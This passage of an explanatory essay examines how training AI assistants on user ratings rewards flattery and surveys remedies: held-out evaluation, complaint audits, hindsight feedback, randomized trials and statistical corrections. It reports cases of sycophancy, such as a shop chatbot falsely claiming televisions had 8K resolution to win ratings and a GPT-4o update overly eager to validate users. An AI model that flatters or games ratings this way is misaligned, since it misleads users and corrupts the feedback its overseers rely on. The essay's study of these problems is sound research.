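These clinicians know their own hospitals, but they may be wrong about how much the payments mattered, because doctors already had other reasons to prescribe opioids. *Perioperative Pain Management and Opioid Stewardship* describes national standards from 2001 that pushed hospitals to treat pain more actively, at a time when experts underestimated how addictive opioids were.

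It is also unclear whether opioids raise satisfaction. *A Multivariable Model of Parent Satisfaction, Pain, and Opioid Administration* describes the research on adults as mixed, since some studies link pain treatment to better ratings and others do not. In *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy*, Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues (2021) found no change in satisfaction scores after one hospital system cut opioid prescriptions for a hip operation. But they had only 25 patients from after the change, so they could have missed a fairly large difference.

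Even if opioids don't raise satisfaction scores, a doctor who guesses that they do may prescribe them and cause harm. Training an assistant involves much less guesswork, because the developer can generate many replies to the same question, score them and reinforce whichever scores best. Doctors may also hold back because they could lose their license or because colleagues may object. So even if satisfaction targets turn out to have done little damage in medicine, that is weak evidence that they are safe for training AI assistants.

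## How could reports count as evidence without rewarding flattery?

Training on users' ratings can teach an assistant to flatter, but developers who stopped collecting ratings would lose information that only users have, such as what they wanted from a conversation and what happened afterwards. Developers and researchers have several ways to keep that information while rewarding flattery less.

### Keeping the test out of the training

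If a developer trains an assistant to earn thumbs-ups, a later count of thumbs-ups shows mainly that the training worked. One proposal is therefore to keep the reports used to judge an assistant separate from anything used to train it.

Developers already do some of this. To improve relationship advice, Anthropic trains Claude on invented scenarios. Claude writes two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude grades them against its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Anthropic uses users' reports for testing. It takes real conversations that people shared through the Feedback button, in which older models were sycophantic, and has the new model continue them. The new model reads the old replies as its own, and because Claude tries to stay consistent, changing course is harder. Anthropic tests conversations about suicide and self-harm in the same way, and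 notes that this measures how well a model recovers from an older model's mistakes, not how it would handle the conversation from the start.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model's safety tests, describes a test built from conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI measured how often the new model made any factual error and how often it repeated the flagged one. It warns that error rates in these conversations are likely to be much higher than in ordinary use.

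Such a test can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each get a random 5% of questions wrong. On the questions users flagged because the old model got them wrong, the old model fails every time and the new one fails 5% of the time. The test compares two models fairly only if neither wrote the flagged replies.

To estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, a developer needs conversations that weren't chosen because the model behaved badly in them. To simulate the deployment of GPT-5.5, OpenAI used a broadly representative sample of recent conversations and labeled the new replies automatically. This can reveal violations of OpenAI's content policies that no user complained about, but a reply can flatter someone without violating those policies.

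Outsiders can't easily tell how far developers keep ratings out of training. The Astra card's section on training data mentions "diverse datasets" and reinforcement learning, but not users' ratings. Anthropic openly uses some reports to adjust its safety filters. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes a company statement that a thumbs-down on a wrongly blocked request helps the company tune the filters. Anyone who is blocked has a reason to click thumbs-down, including people the filter was right to block, so someone has to check these reports too.

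The main objection to separating the data is that the developer can still select for flattery when choosing which version to release. Suppose a company trains 16 versions of an assistant without any user ratings, tries them all on users, and releases the one users rate highest. This is best-of-N sampling with versions instead of replies. If pleasingness varies twice as much as quality between versions, most of the gain is again in pleasingness. The company could instead use ratings only to block a release, for instance when confirmed faults increase, and choose among the remaining versions on other grounds. OpenAI's promise to block launches over bad behavior even when trial numbers look good is a partial step towards this.

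Keeping every report out of training would also have a drawback, because the developer's idea of a good reply would replace the users'. If a model grades replies against a constitution, its grades may never reflect that people hate receiving a draft condolence letter in bullet points.

### Treating complaints and praise differently

A complaint is a good reason to read a transcript. In the earlier example of two assistants, A misled the user in 29% of its reported conversations, compared with 2% of all its conversations. For B the figures were 25% and 4%. An auditor who starts with complaints will therefore find misleading conversations faster than one who reads at random, about 14 times as fast for A and six times as fast for B.

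Praise is weaker evidence. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude conversations with the potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-ups than average. But an auditor can check praise that is specific, such as "It said my invoice was wrong, and my accountant agreed," unlike a general comment such as "So helpful!"

If praise is discounted and only complaints count, the easiest way for an assistant to get a good record is never to upset anyone. Naveed and Fain's objective assistant was the most accurate under pressure and the least liked, so it might well attract more complaints than the strongly sycophantic one. A company that counted complaints without reading them would again reward flattery. Complaints should count against an assistant only once someone has confirmed the fault.

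Checking reports takes time, but the company only needs to check a sample. With 10 million conversations, A would generate 138,000 reports a day. Auditors could read a random 500 of them and get a good idea of what share are justified.

### Asking again after the consequences

Someone who rates advice as soon as she receives it is partly predicting how it will turn out, and the assistant has just influenced that prediction. An assistant that makes her too optimistic gets a better rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting *hindsight feedback*, which people give after they have seen the consequences.

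The team tested this in an imaginary online shop. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the full product details, so the customer has to ask it. The team scored the outcome as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. If a customer paid $1,250 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,000, the score would be 0.8.

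During training, a large language model played the customer and chose the better of two chatbot conversations. In one version it chose immediately, and in the other it first learned how the purchase had turned out. Training on immediate feedback made the simulated customers steadily more satisfied while their actual outcomes got worse. One chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

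The team then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, both based on the same small open model. People rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then return the product, and the team used these returns to measure regret.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
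| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average outcome score (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have thought the two chatbots were equally good, but the second ratings differ by more than a point on a five-point scale.

Immediate ratings were sometimes useful, though. People who gave higher immediate ratings to the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback also tended to have better outcomes. There was no significant correlation for the other chatbot. This makes sense, because customers can judge the service immediately only if the chatbot tells them the truth about the products.

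Many consequences take months to appear, so Liang and colleagues suggest having a model simulate them. That model can predict the outcome without seeing what the chatbot told the customer. Its predictions may be wrong, but the chatbot cannot improve its score by making them more optimistic.

The biggest difficulty is that many conversations have no outcome as clear as a missing feature. If a woman asks whether her boyfriend is manipulating her, no simulation can establish what he is like. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated, multi-stage situations will need other forms of simulation. Even in the shop, people who bought nothing learned nothing further, so someone the chatbot wrongly talked out of a good purchase had no reason to lower the second rating.

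Waiting is not enough by itself either. In Anthropic's data, conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still received above-average ratings, even though some of the users had acted on those beliefs. These users still needed to learn the facts.

Luck also affects how users judge advice in hindsight. If an assistant correctly puts the chance of rain at 20%, one user in five gets wet and may blame the advice. Over thousands of conversations the effect of luck averages out, but only if the users who stayed dry also respond. Otherwise the assistant may learn to recommend an umbrella every day.

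### Comparing people at random

Some effects are hard for users to attribute to an assistant even when they know all the facts. Researchers can detect these effects by randomly assigning people to different conditions and comparing how they fare, without asking them what caused their outcomes.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked for new ChatGPT messages from any device. Before the study, 84.4% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity rather than for company.

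Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the experiment, when people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 among the 442 who answered a follow-up survey. The two-week group also reported seeing more people in person and having more social support. The groups did not differ significantly in emotional state, general well-being, or time spent working.

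This would have been difficult to learn from complaints. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 42.3% of the answers described little or no change, 41.5% an improvement, and 8.8% a change for the worse or a mixed one. Only 7.7% mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to overlook the effects of things that didn't happen, such as a question they never asked a colleague. Few people would click thumbs-down on a correct recipe because they got it from an AI instead of calling their mother.

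The result needs to be replicated. The researchers planned the sample to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times what they found. If there were no real effect, a result at least as large as theirs would arise by chance about 3% of the time. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%). People also knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable. Loneliness was self-reported, so if giving up AI changed the standards people used to judge their own loneliness, random assignment could not remove that change. About 19% of those who finished the two-week condition broke the rules at least once, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

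The experiment also compared having an assistant with not having one, so it does not show that ChatGPT behaved badly. To learn about conduct, a developer would have to assign people to different versions, such as one that answers every question at once and one that sometimes suggests asking a friend. This may take many more people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups in a single survey,

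people needed in each group ≈ 16 / *d*².

Detecting a difference of 0.10 takes 1,600 people per group, and detecting a difference of 0.02 takes 40,000. Few universities could recruit that many, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may use a chatbot differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations. A company could avoid this problem by comparing versions in ordinary use, but it would be experimenting on people who may not realize it. That is hard to defend if the company suspects that one version is harmful.

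Random assignment also does little good if the company measures the wrong outcome. OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic GPT-4o update probably showed correctly which version people liked more. But according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a team inside the company had already found the update too eager to validate people and keep them talking. Loneliness, money lost or the number of false beliefs would have been better outcomes to compare.

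### Pairing reports with audits

A company that has both an audit and a user's report of the same conversation can learn most when the two disagree. The table shows what the company should do in each case, using the figures for 10,000 conversations with assistant B and assuming for now that the auditors make no mistakes.

| | Audit finds that the assistant did wrong | Audit finds no wrong |
|---|---|---|
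| **User complained** | 32 conversations. Correct the fault, tell the user, and look for the same fault in conversations nobody reported. | 96 conversations. Ask the user what happened, and check what the reply implied or left out. If the reply still seems right, don't train against it. |
| **User praised the reply or reported nothing** | 368 conversations. Don't reward the reply. Use it to test new versions, and warn the user if there is still time to prevent harm. | 9,504 conversations. Leave the conduct alone, but ask some of these users again later and have a second auditor read some of the transcripts. |

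A company that audited only complaints would miss the 368 misleading conversations that nobody reported. It therefore also has to read a random sample of unreported conversations, even though only about one in 27 of them will be misleading.

Real auditors make mistakes, and a user who complains may know something they don't, such as what her landlord said about the notice. Reading thousands of transcripts also requires language models, whose judgment is uneven. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a model played 30 kinds of vulnerable user, such as someone with mania who wants help with a risky plan. It held 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and other models graded the chatbots' conduct.

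The team compared these grades with 488 ratings by 27 clinicians. The model's grades correlated at 0.49 with an individual clinician's ratings, while two clinicians' ratings of the same item correlated at 0.41. This gap mostly reflects how much individual clinicians vary, rather than the model being better than they are. If we correct for that variation, the model's correlation with what the clinicians had in common would be at least 0.49 / √0.41 ≈ 0.77. The model seems to be a fairly good substitute for an average clinician, though it would share any blind spot that clinicians have in common.

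Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that the risk was highest when supportive replies reinforced the user's particular problem, and that it grew as conversations went on. For example, reassurance may help most people but lead someone with an anxious attachment to keep seeking more of it. An auditor who reads only one warm reply will find nothing wrong with it.

Models can do much worse in other settings. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions. The model recognized only about a fifth of the kinds of defect, and in one batch it reported no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23.

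Companies therefore need people to check the automated auditor, but privacy limits which conversations people may read. In a 2025 study, Anthropic compared Claude's labels with human raters' on conversations from users who had, for example, submitted feedback or reported a bug. This respects other users' privacy, but Claude's labels might be less accurate for conversations that users would never choose to share.

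### Correcting for what users miss

A company can use the formula for planted errors to correct the report rates of assistants A and B. Epidemiologists use the same correction when a medical test misses some sick people and gives false alarms for some healthy ones, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains where it comes from. All reports come either from conversations that were misleading or from conversations that were not:

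report rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (report rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | B, using A's detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report rate | 1.38% | 1.28% | 1.28% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Detection rate | 20% | 8% | 20% |
| Calculation | 0.38 / 19 | 0.28 / 7 | 0.28 / 19 |
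| Estimated true rate | 2% | 4% | 1.5% |

With the right detection rates, the formula gives the true figures, which show that B misleads people twice as often as A. But if the company measures detection only for A and assumes that B's users are equally observant, it will estimate that B misleads people in 1.5% of conversations and conclude that B is better.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can happen with real models. Two language models judged answers to biology questions by two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. But when Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same pair of error rates, Gemma appeared 33 points less accurate than Qwen with one judge and 22 points less accurate with the other. The uncorrected scores put Gemma only about 12 points behind, so the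 correction made the error worse.

Measuring the rates separately for each model is necessary but may not be enough. When Fiedler did this with the same formula, the interval for the difference under one judge ran from −64 to +53 points. That judge was only 9 percentage points more likely to accept a correct answer from Gemma than a wrong one. The formula divides by this gap, so a small gap magnifies every error. If the gap is zero, the reports contain no information about the true rate, and the formula fails.

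Because B's gap is only 7 points, 10,000 conversations would leave the company's estimate of 4% uncertain by about 3 points either way, even if it knew both of B's rates exactly. A million conversations would reduce this to about 0.3 points. But if the company believed the false-alarm rate was 1% when it was actually 1.1%, the same report rate would mean a true rate of 2.6%, and more conversations would not reveal the mistake.

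The company therefore has to estimate the rates from conversations it knows to be misleading or not. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a separate *calibration* set for the equivalent problem with model judges. For users' reports, auditors could read 5,000 random conversations with B. They would find about 200 misleading ones, and users would have reported about 16 of those, a detection rate of 8%.

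But an audit of that size already shows that B misleads people in about 4% of conversations, plus or minus half a percentage point, so the company hardly needs the formula that month. The formula is more useful between audits, when reports keep arriving and nobody has read the transcripts. It works only as long as users notice and report errors as often as before. A new model, a new tone or a more prominent feedback button could change that, in which case the company would have to audit again.

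### Who may overrule a satisfied user?

This checking means someone else's judgment can outweigh the user's. Suppose the woman who asked about her boyfriend clicks thumbs-up, an auditor decides the reply gave her a distorted picture of him, and the developer trains the assistant to stop giving such replies. She could fairly object that this is paternalistic, because strangers have decided they know what is good for her.

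She has a strong case. She has lived with this man, while the auditor has only read a few pages about him. Clinicians who read the same chatbot reply often disagree, so whether she is overruled may depend on which expert gets her transcript. The developer also has its own interests, and may call a kind of reply harmful because it is expensive, embarrassing or likely to end in a lawsuit. When it changes the assistant, the change affects everyone, including people who knew what they were getting and liked it. OpenAI states that Astra should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age, yet some adults want an exclusive relationship with a chatbot and know that it is a chatbot. If a developer dismisses every satisfied user who disagrees with its standards, it can't learn from them when those standards are wrong.

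The case for overruling her is that she wanted a true answer and was pleased because she thought she had received one. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that someone may stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he does not want to fall into the river. Discounting her thumbs-up for a false answer interferes much less, since it doesn't stop her from doing anything, and it serves a purpose she already has. The developer would also influence her by deferring to her ratings, because an assistant trained on them will shape her beliefs without anyone having considered whether it should.

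Mill's bridge example also shows the limit of this argument. He thought that if crossing was merely risky, people should warn the man and let him decide. The loneliness experiment is closer to this case. If using ChatGPT for work makes people slightly lonelier, they should know, but many will reasonably decide that the time it saves is worth it. Zhao and colleagues suggest designing assistants that support contact between people rather than giving up AI.

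The developer can reasonably set aside a user's praise when it depends on a falsehood she would want to know about, or when the reply harms someone else, such as the brother who never gets his apology. Her approval can't settle the second case, because the harm isn't hers to accept. A more doubtful reason is that the assistant has lowered her standards. This can be true, but outside influences shape everyone's standards, so a developer could use the argument to dismiss any user. The developer should need evidence for it, such as a fixed set of transcripts that she used to tell apart and no longer can.

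None of these grounds applies when people simply want different things. If one person wants blunt criticism of a poem and another wants encouragement, and both know which they are getting, the developer should offer both. The developer also needs a stronger justification for taking something away. Withdrawing a companion that someone talks to every night needs much more justification than ignoring a click in a training run.

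When a developer claims that users would withdraw their praise if they knew the facts, it can test that claim. It could take a random sample of satisfied users whose conversations auditors judged bad and, with their permission, show them what the assistant got wrong. If most keep their positive ratings, and nobody else was harmed, the developer should start by questioning the auditors' judgment.
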